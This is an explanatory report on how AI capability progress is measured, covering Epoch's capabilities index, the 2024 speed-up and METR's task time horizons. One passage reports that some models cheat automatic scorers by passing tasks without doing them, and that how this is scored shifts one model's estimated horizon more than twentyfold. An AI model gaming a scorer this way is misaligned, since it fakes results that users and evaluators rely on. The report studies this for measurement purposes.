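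The analyst can conclude that ability rose by 3.3 units between years 4 and 7, although the two systems never took the same exam. This is correct, because the IQ tripled three times and each tripling adds ln 3, or about 1.1 units. The link is possible because the year-5 system took both exams. If the analyst didn't know how the slopes compared, they would need at least two shared systems, and many more if the scores were noisy.

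Ho and colleagues estimated abilities, difficulties and slopes for 179 models and 38 benchmarks from 1,324 scores, which cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because those models do little to link the benchmarks. They then chose the values that best reproduced the known scores. The fit didn't use release dates or training compute, so the method didn't build in a steady rise over time.

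The benchmark scores don't determine the scale's zero or the size of its unit. The predicted scores would all stay the same if we added 5 to every ability and difficulty, or if we doubled the abilities and difficulties and halved the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4's estimated ability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65.

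Most of the researchers work at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress and publishes an updated version of the scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* says the index draws on nearly 40 benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 on Epoch's scale and GPT-5 is at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the distance between them.

### What holds the series together

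The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. The assumption holds fairly well, as that number explains on average 71 percent of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results. But Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. If developers shift their effort towards the skills that most benchmarks test, the index will rise faster than ability in general.

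The choice of benchmarks matters too. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without adding any information about the models. When Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random, the estimated rate of progress among the best models mostly stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year, compared with 0.55 for the full set. They also found that models came out 0.12 units higher on benchmarks whose results large AI companies had published than on other benchmarks. That gap equals two or three months of progress, but it was not statistically significant.

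When nearly all models score close to zero on a new benchmark, almost any high estimate of its difficulty fits the results. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how hard the newest benchmarks are. They also combined results from different testers, who may have used different prompts or software. Such differences can change a score by tens of points, as they did on ARC-AGI-3.

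The S-shaped curve is an assumption, though it has some theoretical support. Fogelson and colleagues derive from the scaling law for loss that, near perfect accuracy, multiplying compute by a fixed factor adds a fixed number of nines, which is almost the same as adding a fixed amount to the log-odds. With commonly used constants, halving the errors takes about 90 times as much compute. But their derivation assumes that errors are independent, which is seldom true in practice.

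Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line, cut off at 0 and 100 percent, in place of the curve. It explained 86.8 percent of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4 percent for the curve, so the scores provide little evidence about which shape is right. But the two shapes imply very different units. Going from 90 to 99 percent is a smaller step than going from 50 to 60 on the straight line, but about six times larger on the curve.

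### The speed-up of 2024

Ho and colleagues fitted two joined lines to the best models' abilities over time and found a bend in April 2024, where progress sped up from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. This was slightly less than the twofold increase they had set as their threshold for an acceleration. When they tested the method on simulated data, it usually detected a real doubling within two or three months, but it also detected an acceleration where there was none in an average of 38 percent of simulations.

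Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* describes a similar analysis of 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. The trend is based only on the 17 models that set a new record. Epoch tried 5,000 possible dates for a bend in the trend and got the best fit with 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, 1.85 times as fast.

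Epoch refitted the lines to random resamples of the data to see how much the result depended on particular models. The middle 90 percent of estimates ran from 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and from March 2023 to August 2024 for its date. The bent line scored better than a straight one in about 90 percent of resamples on AIC and about 80 percent on BIC, two standard measures of fit that penalise extra complexity. Some speed-up therefore looks likely on this index, but its size and date are uncertain.

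The bend is visible in the individual scores. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, and thirteen months later the record was only 127.3, held by GPT-4 Turbo. A year after that, o3 reached 146.8. But the slow early rate depends on a few older models with very uncertain scores. GPT-4's 90 percent interval runs from 114.6 to 132.7, which is wider than a year's progress at the faster rate.

Epoch AI compared the bent line only with a straight one, so progress may have accelerated gradually rather than at one point. Epoch also warns in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a web summary of the paper by Ho and colleagues, that real accelerations may be more continuous than a single bend.

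Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight kinds of trend, including straight lines, bent lines, and exponential and hyperbolic curves. The researchers fitted each to the earlier data and checked how well it predicted the results of models released over the next six months. They did this for the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of maths tests and a coding test called WeirdML V2.

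On the first three, the best predictions came from separate lines for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and for other models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The first of them, o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024. If progress jumped then, the earlier analysis would have had trouble showing it, because it required its two lines to meet. It could easily have shown a bend several months earlier instead.

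WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers may not have trained for. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so an acceleration could have gone undetected. The three metrics that did show acceleration mostly involve programming and maths, where computers can check answers automatically, so developers can train models by trial and error. These metrics also overlap, since the maths index uses tests that feed into the main index.

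Epoch AI later reported that the record score on the index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The slower rate is for a different kind of model, not an earlier period, so comparing the two doesn't give a second estimate of the 2024 speed-up. The rates do suggest that progress on the index has stayed fast since then without accelerating again.

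### Whether the speed-up survives a change of scale

Rescaling the index could remove the acceleration. On Epoch's figures, counting each point above 127 as 0.54 of a point would do so. The speed-up therefore depends on whether a point above 127 represents as much progress as a point below it.

The fitted model gives some reason to think so. If points above 127 counted for half as much, scores on every benchmark that spans 127 would have to start rising almost twice as steeply with ability at exactly that level. A single smooth curve for all the tests is simpler. But this argument assumes the S-shape is roughly right, and a straight line fits the scores just as well. Anyone defending the acceleration should check that it also appears under the straight line.

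*General capability* compares the index to IQ, whose intervals also come from modelling assumptions. Going from 115 to 130 isn't necessarily the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100, even though both are 15 points. The post adds that people design benchmarks partly in response to existing models, which could affect findings such as the acceleration of 2024.

People's impressions don't match the index's units very well either. In the longer series that Ho and colleagues fitted, an early GPT-3 model scored 1.01, GPT-4 scored 1.62 and GPT-5 scored 2.61. The jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is more than one and a half times the earlier one, yet many people found it less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change less noticeable, and that the older model's score is less reliable. People may also value a unit of ability less at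 the higher level.

Some comparisons don't depend on units. In Epoch AI's published scores, the reasoning model o1-mini reached 136 in September 2024, while GPT-4.5, a much larger model without reasoning training, reached 137 in February 2025. No increasing rescaling of the index can change the order of the two scores or the five months between the releases. The scores are so close and so uncertain that either model might be ahead, but five months is a long time to gain so little. This supports a one-off jump when reasoning models appeared. It doesn't show that reasoning models then improved faster, because their later scores were mostly in a range that other models hadn't reached.

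To settle how large the steps are, researchers need an outside anchor, a quantity with a meaning of its own that they can measure at both low and high levels of ability. Human working time is one candidate. Ho and colleagues found that their scale predicts METR's time horizon quite well:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × ability − 4.58)

The formula explained 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. It implies that each 0.1-unit gain in ability multiplies the time horizon by about 1.45, wherever on the scale the model starts. If so, a point on the index has a consistent meaning, and the acceleration of 2024 means that time horizons really did start doubling faster.

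The index is anchored to task length, which grows about 7.6-fold a year when the index rises at a steady 0.55 units annually. A plot in hours instead of doublings will therefore show more progress each year than the year before, even if the index follows a straight line. Whether going from one hour to two is as big a step as going from one month to two depends on what people want the system to do. Time horizons also come mainly from software tasks, so they can't show whether the speed-up extends to other kinds of work.

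Training compute is another possible anchor. Within a family of models that share data and algorithms, Ho and colleagues estimate how much ability a tenfold increase in compute adds. The estimated gain was about 0.41 units for LLaMA and 0.46 for LLaMA 2, but only 0.28 for the newer LLaMA 3.1. If compute is the right anchor, units near the top of the scale may be harder to gain than units near the bottom, in which case the real acceleration was larger than the index shows. But each estimate is based on only four models, and Ho and colleagues say they can't explain the low figure for LLaMA 3.1. A better estimate would need compute figures for more of the leading models, which companies increasingly don't disclose.

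### Gaps in the public record

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) began as a forecast of AI milestones but became an audit of the data. Its record, which runs to 12 August 2026, covers 62 AI systems, 35 open-weight and 27 closed. Training compute estimates are available for all the open-weight systems but only eight of the closed ones, none of them from 2026. METR time horizons are available for 26 of the closed systems and none of the open-weight ones. Only seven systems have both a compute estimate and a time horizon.

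With seven systems, a researcher can draw a line relating compute to task length but can't tell whether compute caused the improvement. Better algorithms and longer processing at the time of use would produce a similar line. Filling in the missing values statistically is also risky, because they are missing in a pattern that depends on which company made the system and when.

However, seven seems too low a count for the whole public record. The data Epoch AI published with its analysis of the speed-up include both a METR time horizon and a compute estimate for 15 systems. Eight of those are open-weight models released since June 2024, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking. Costa used only results from version 1.1 of METR's test, and Epoch's figures probably come from the original version, so a researcher would need to know how scores on the two versions relate to combine them.

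Costa also found that 52 of the record's 71 quantitative findings (73 percent) came from one source, METR's time-horizon programme. The record draws on 16 sources, but their contributions are so unequal that he calculates an effective number of 1.85. If METR's tasks favour a certain kind of model, all 52 results may share the same bias, so they can't confirm one another as results from separate groups could. Only six of the 71 findings came from peer-reviewed publications.

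When testers replace one version of a test with another, analysts need a link between the old scores and the new. Costa used a simple one:

new score = constant + slope × old score

with both scores on some chosen scale. A slope of 1 means that the new version shifts all scores by the same amount and leaves the trend unchanged. For seven systems with results on both versions of METR's test, using the logarithm of task length, he found a slope of 1.206, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.02 to 1.39. A doubling on the old version then corresponds to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. If task length had been doubling every seven months on the old version, it would double every 5.8 months on the new one, with the same systems and the same release dates.

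Costa made a similar comparison between MMLU and a harder successor, MMLU-Pro, using six systems. Here the slope depended on the scale.

| Scale for both scores | Slope from MMLU to MMLU-Pro |
| --- | --- |
| Log-odds | 0.98 |
| Probit (similar to log-odds, based on the normal curve) | 1.04 |
| Percentage points | 1.31 |
| Logarithm of the score | 1.98 |

On a log-odds scale, progress looks about equally fast on MMLU and MMLU-Pro. In percentage points, it looks 31 percent faster on MMLU-Pro, largely because high scores on MMLU leave less room to improve. MMLU-Pro also has more answer options and requires more reasoning, so the two tests may measure slightly different abilities.

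These links are much too uncertain to use for correcting a trend. With so few systems, the comparisons had an 80 percent chance of detecting a slope about 25 percent away from 1, and little chance of detecting a small difference. The log-odds slope for MMLU could be anywhere from 0.79 to 1.16. Costa's method also treats the old scores as exact, which tends to make the slopes too low if those scores contain random errors. The audit is a preprint by a single author, who chose the systems himself and doesn't claim they are a complete or representative sample.

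Costa estimates that detecting a slope that differed from 1 by 10 percent would take about 31 shared systems for METR's test and 23 for the two MMLU tests. Fewer might be enough if testers chose systems from across the whole range of scores. He proposes that testers run the same panel of open-weight models on every new version of a test. Anyone can keep a copy of these models, so they will still be available after companies withdraw their older closed ones.

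## Task time horizons: how the settings of one measure move its trend

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI models can do, measures progress by the length of the tasks the models can finish. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its graph became one of the best known in AI, and forecasters use it to predict when AI will do a month's work unaided. But METR's later figures for the doubling time range from 89 to 197 days, depending on which models it counts. How it treats cheating can also change one model's result more than twentyfold.

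### From timed tasks to a trend

Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks, mostly in software. The 66 shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take people 1 to 30 seconds. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours. A typical nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. The last seven are eight-hour problems in machine learning research.

METR timed skilled professionals as they attempted most of the tasks. The attempts took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. The researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks.

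Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure. Where a task had a graded score, the researchers set a pass mark at roughly human level. They then fitted a curve to each model's results:

probability of success = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

This is the S-shaped curve behind the combined index, with the logarithm of the task's length, t, as its difficulty. The researchers chose h and β to fit each model's results. The same formula is simpler in odds:

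odds of success = (h / t)^β

When t equals h, the model has an even chance of success, so h is its 50 percent time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If a model has a horizon of one hour and a slope of 1, it succeeds at 80 percent of 15-minute tasks and 20 percent of four-hour tasks. With a slope of 0.5, it succeeds at 80 percent of tasks just under four minutes long and 20 percent of 16-hour tasks.

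Finally, Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the leading models' horizons against release date. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, from April 2025, a horizon of 110 minutes. On the fitted line, the horizon doubles every 207 days, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 166 to 240.

The horizon refers to human working time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A long task also has to be one connected piece of work, so a thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task.

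METR designed the measure partly to avoid saturation. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that no single benchmark had questions easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so METR combined three sets of tasks and put them on one scale using the time they take humans. Time has no maximum, so testers can extend the scale by adding longer tasks. Pass-or-fail marking doesn't necessarily make the trend jump, because an improving model begins to pass tasks of different lengths at different times.

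### Reliability and the length of a task

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple explanation for why models fail at longer tasks. Perhaps a model has a constant chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of human working time. This is p^k again, with minutes in place of steps, and it gives

probability of success = 2^(−t/h)

In this model, where h is the 50 percent horizon, the 80 percent horizon is h × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32h. A horizon that doubles every seven months means only that the failure rate per minute halves every seven months.

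Sinha and colleagues made a related argument in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). Under p^k, a model can complete tasks of ln s / ln p steps with a success rate of s, so the same small gain in p lengthens the horizon more when p is already close to 100 percent. Raising p from 99.0 to 99.1 percent adds about 8 steps to the 50 percent horizon, but raising it from 99.8 to 99.9 percent adds about 347 steps and doubles the horizon.

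Their experiments also showed why the failure rate may not stay constant. They gave models the plan and the necessary facts, so the models only had to carry out the steps. Accuracy still fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when they could see their earlier ones. Models that reasoned before answering largely avoided this problem.

METR's results don't fit a constant failure rate very well. On the original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09 rather than the 0.32 that a constant failure rate implies. The table compares the horizons that Ord's formula and METR's formula imply for the same model at other success rates, using a slope of 0.58 for METR's curve, calculated from those two horizons.

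| Success rate | Constant failure rate | METR's formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 11 hours | 52 hours |
| 50% | 4 h 49 min | 4 h 49 min |
| 80% | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 90% | 44 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes | 7 seconds |

The seven-second figure shouldn't be taken seriously. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

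The curve is probably so flat because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR now runs each task six times. If all tasks shared GPT-5's average failure rate per minute, at most about 7 percent of them would have the same result in all six runs.

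Ord's idea can still hold for each task. Suppose every task has its own constant failure rate, and these rates follow an exponential distribution. The average success rate on tasks of length t is then 1 / (1 + t/h), where h is the 50 percent horizon. This is METR's formula with a slope of 1, and it makes the 80 percent horizon a quarter of the 50 percent horizon. Kwa and colleagues found ratios between a quarter and a sixth, so most models come close to this. For Opus 4.5, the failure rates would have to vary more across tasks than this distribution allows.

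### The success level

Over the long run, the choice between a 50 and an 80 percent success rate barely changed the trend. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80 percent horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50 percent horizon every 207.

The choice of success rate can matter a great deal when comparing two particular models. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives GPT-5's horizons as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent. Opus 4.5 came out less than four months later. Its 50 percent horizon was more than twice as long as GPT-5's, a much faster increase than the seven-month doubling trend, but its 80 percent horizon was only 8 percent longer, a much slower increase than the trend.

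The required success rate also affects forecasts. In *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, raising it from 50 to 80 percent moves the predicted date for AI completing month-long tasks back by a few months on the recent trend and by about a year on the long-run trend. A fivefold gap between the two horizons is 2.3 doublings, which take longer on the slower long-run trend.

Results from OpenAI's own research work show a larger effect. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's formula to these figures, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths, gives the following horizons.

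| Success level | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

OpenAI's agents improved almost as fast as METR's recent trend when the horizon is measured at 50 percent success, but they hardly improved at 80 percent. Success rose more in log-odds on the long tasks than on the shorter ones, so the curve of success against task length flattened and its 80 percent point moved little. The 19-month figure is very uncertain because each month's horizons come from only two success rates, and the 80 percent point is far below the lengths of the tasks tested.

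Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reaches a similar conclusion from more of the data. He estimates 80 percent horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear or impossible tasks, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's tasks and Epoch AI's capabilities index are 33 and 41 times longer. He also finds that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than those estimates suggest. Part of the gap in length arises because the two kinds of test use different people's working times.

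### The people and the tasks

METR's professionals did each task without knowing the project, as a new employee would. Kwa and colleagues also tested models on real changes to METR's own software, and found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The models' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times. If OpenAI's task lengths are closer to a maintainer's time, familiarity with the project could account for most of the 33-fold gap, leaving a factor of between two and seven.

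A constant factor of this kind leaves the doubling time unchanged, but an error that varies with task length would change it. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's tasks. SWE-bench's task lengths are annotators' estimates. The researchers suspect these estimates understate how long a contractor would take on the easier tasks. This would make weak models' horizons too short and exaggerate the growth rate.

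In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR used a small, biased sample of people and unrealistic tasks. All the tasks can be scored automatically, none involve working with others, and few penalize mistakes. Kwa and colleagues had checked part of this by rating tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness". Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. The lack of realism therefore clearly inflates the horizons, but its effect on the trend is less certain because even METR's messier tasks could be scored automatically.

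METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other fields, such as self-driving and computer use. Growth again looked exponential, but the horizons varied widely across fields.

Even if human task times were measured perfectly, a tenfold increase in human time may not always be an equal step in difficulty for an AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose with human time for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose roughly as assumed elsewhere. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks.

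If models improved steadily, they would cross the flat stretch quickly and their horizons would seem to accelerate. Leading models crossed it between 2023 and early 2025, when the trend appeared to speed up. But the flat stretch can't explain all of the faster growth. On METR's newer tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes, and Opus 4.5, nine months later, had a horizon of 320 minutes. Both are above 30 minutes, and the horizon still doubled every 3.7 months between them.

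Those newer tasks are one of the settings. In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53.

| Model | Horizon on original tasks | Horizon on newer tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

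Revising the tasks shortened the measured doubling time of the horizon between GPT-4 and GPT-5 from 187 days to 148. But it reduced the measured growth from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, from a factor of 2.1 to 1.5.

METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. It also switched to different testing software, which made less difference overall. GPT-4o's horizon on the original tasks fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes with the new software, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes.

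### The fit, the window and cheating

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that stops a fitted curve from taking an extreme shape. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent, although the tasks and the models' answers stayed the same.

Estimates for the strongest models are the most sensitive to such details, because these models fail so few tasks that the 50 percent point lies near or beyond the longest ones. Suppose a model succeeds at 80 percent of two-hour tasks. Its 50 percent horizon is 20 hours if the slope of its curve is 0.6, but 14.5 hours if the slope is 0.7.

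The choice of starting year matters far more for forecasts. The doubling times below are from METR's January update. The last column shows when the time horizon would reach 167 hours, or one month of work, at each rate, starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Month-long tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | 197 days | 3.6-fold | July 2028 |
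| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | February 2027 |

The fit since 2019 uses the original tasks for the three oldest models, which METR couldn't easily retest. Starting later better reflects recent methods, but it leaves fewer models, so one unusual release can tilt the line. Even the fit since 2023 has a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time.

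People who accept the fast rate may still expect it to end. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January update, argues that growth will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) takes up a sizable share of spending on computing. On that view, developers gained speed by quickly expanding reinforcement learning while it was a cheap part of training, and they can't keep expanding it faster than their whole budget grows.

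Different ways of scoring cheating produced the widest gap between estimates for a single model. Some models find a way to satisfy the automatic scorer without doing the task. METR looks for such attempts with keyword searches and language models, and people review the flagged attempts. In June 2026, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if cheating attempts were excluded, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success.

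The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is 4.6 doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Counting it as failure may be too harsh, because the model might have managed the task honestly. Leaving the attempts out makes the model look too capable if it cheats mostly on tasks it can't do. For someone who wants to delegate work to the model, 11.3 hours is the most useful figure, since a faked result is a failure to them.

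### Three curves through the same points

Kwa and colleagues found that an exponential, which has a constant doubling time, fitted the horizons up to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. The main alternatives are a curve whose doubling time keeps shrinking, and a series of S-curves that looks exponential until the last one levels off.

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, has argued for faster-than-exponential growth in time horizons. He finds it implausible that an AI that could reliably do any task that takes a professional ten years would need four more doublings to manage 160-year tasks. He also expects going from one-day to ten-day tasks to require fewer new skills than going from six-minute to one-hour tasks. If models acquire skills at a steady rate, each doubling should take less time than the last.

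Suppose each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, and the next takes D months. The total time for all future doublings is

D × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10 × D

If D is four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. An infinite horizon need only mean that the AI can do any task people can do, however long, not that its ability is infinite. One reply to Kokotajlo illustrated this with chess. Programs' strength rose continuously, but the thinking time per move that a grandmaster would need to beat the best program rose until programs overtook people, and then became infinite. Another objection is that the skills for long tasks may be harder to learn, because examples of long projects are scarce.

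Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, propose S-curves instead. They fitted one to METR's data and found that growth had been fastest on 6 June 2025 and was already slowing. Their fuller model multiplies two S-curves, one for basic ability and one for reasoning:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

In this model, base ability grows fastest in November 2024 and reasoning in June 2026. The paper proves that a product of several staggered S-curves can grow roughly exponentially until the last one passes its midpoint. After that, the exponential trend would continue only if new breakthroughs kept arriving.

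The single S-curve fitted much better than METR's exponential, with typical errors of about 5 minutes instead of 18. But Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes, while METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the time horizons. An error of five minutes is small for GPT-5 but more than 150 times GPT-2's entire horizon. Measuring in minutes therefore gives the early models very little weight, and the fit depends mostly on the last few releases. Ge and colleagues consider continued exponential growth plausible and want to show how little the data can rule out.

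The three views make different predictions, and later models provide some evidence.

| Curve | Prediction | Later evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential, doubling every seven months | Just under 20 hours by the end of 2026 | About 12 hours by February 2026 |
| Faster than exponential (*AI 2027*) | 4 hours at 80% success by the end of 2025, months by late 2026 | 4 hours in early 2026, about 9 hours in late 2026 |
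| Single S-curve | Never much above 200 minutes | 320 minutes, then about 12 hours |
| Two S-curves | Less than fourfold growth after June 2026 | METR still reports exponential growth on some tasks |

The single S-curve failed quickly. Its midpoint was in June 2025, when the record was about 100 minutes, and an S-curve's ceiling is twice its height at the midpoint, so the implied ceiling was about 200 minutes. Opus 4.5 had already passed that when Ge and colleagues published in February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, had a horizon of about 12 hours, and even the lower end of its confidence interval is over five hours.

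The seven-month exponential also looks too slow. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says that in January, before she heard of Opus 4.6's result, she predicted a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year. She had started from the long-run trend and raised her estimate in case it had sped up. By March she considered the forecast much too conservative. In May METR added Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. The 89-day doubling time implies a horizon of about 15 hours for that model, and the 197-day doubling time implies 8 to 9 hours.

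*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than has been measured so far. In August 2025, a commenter replying to tdo called GPT-5's 80 percent time horizon of 25 minutes strong evidence against the scenario's curve, which would reach four hours by the end of that year. Naam's chart shows Mythos Preview at four hours in early 2026, only a few months later than predicted. But the curve then rises to tasks that take months, while Naam's comparison with OpenAI's results implies an 80 percent horizon of about nine hours on METR-style tasks. These delays are evidence against that curve, but a gentler acceleration could still fit.

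The fall in doubling time from seven months to three or four could be the start of continuing acceleration or a one-off change in 2024. One reason to expect more acceleration is that AI may now be speeding up its own development. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports METR's finding that since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's own capability index, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of this speedup to AI. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Naam cites an economic analysis in which higher spending and other inputs explain much of the increase.

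Kokotajlo has become more confident of a rapid acceleration. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him saying "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all".

The two-part S-curve is harder to test, because it predicts little slowing before June 2026, and by then METR's tasks had become too easy to measure the best models precisely.

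### Why the long tasks ran out

The horizon has no maximum, but METR can't measure it reliably far beyond the longest tasks in its set. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR couldn't tell how much further its abilities went. The confidence interval for the model's horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, that range covers more than a year of progress.

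METR now warns on its website that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The January revision raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but people had completed only five of the 31 under timed conditions, and the other times are estimates. Errors in those estimates would distort the trend for the newest models.

Timing people on long tasks takes many hours of work. About half of the human attempts at METR's original longer tasks succeeded. At that rate, timing three successful attempts at each of thirty 40-hour tasks would take about 7,000 hours, nearly three times the total for the original study. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, METR will need tasks eight times as long a year later, and it will have to find people who can finish them.

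METR has therefore started to use other measures. Its September 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 relied on five difficult tasks rather than a single time horizon (METR, 2026). One of the tasks was a low-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an "expenditure horizon" based on the same contest. It is the budget at which an AI and a human would achieve the same improvement. The AI is the cheaper choice only below that budget. METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that people spend about $2,500 for each 1 percent gain in training speed. It gave six models up to $10,000 per run and found expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300. This measure counts partial improvement and needs no pass mark, but so far it covers only one kind of work.

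*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) contains METR's first major update to the time-horizon graph since the spring. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of a report by MIT Technology Review, says the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on work that requires judgment than on coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

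The slowdown predicted by the two-part S-curve has therefore not appeared on tasks that computers can check. There is no comparable trend yet for judgment tasks. A score of zero useful evaluations doesn't show whether the models were close to producing one, and METR will need to test several generations of models to see how fast they improve.

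## From ability to effects: thresholds in value, human comparison and policy

Steady gains in ability can have sudden effects even when testers measure the ability perfectly. AI Impacts gives the example of boats. Suppose the nearest island is 100 kilometres away and the range of boats grows by 5 percent a year. A boat with a range of 96 kilometres can't reach the island, but next year's boat, with a range of 101, can. The 100-kilometre range is a payoff threshold, a level of ability at which practical value rises sharply although ability rises steadily. Partial credit can remove a jump from a test score, but it can't remove this one, because sailors can now reach an island they couldn't reach before.

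### Why effort can smooth out the payoff

In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Grace (2018) includes the boats in a list of reasons to expect a sudden jump near AGI, but finds none of the reasons very convincing. AI Impacts objects to the boat argument because people work harder when there is more to gain.

Suppose guns fire bullets at 100 metres per second and would become a hundred times more useful at just over 500, while other increases in speed would help only slightly. Manufacturers would then be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much on making the faster gun. Buyers would get a gun that is a hundred times better and nearly a hundred times more expensive, so value for money would hardly change, but the speed of the best gun may have jumped fivefold. If this argument is right, technical metrics are more likely to jump than the metrics people care about directly.

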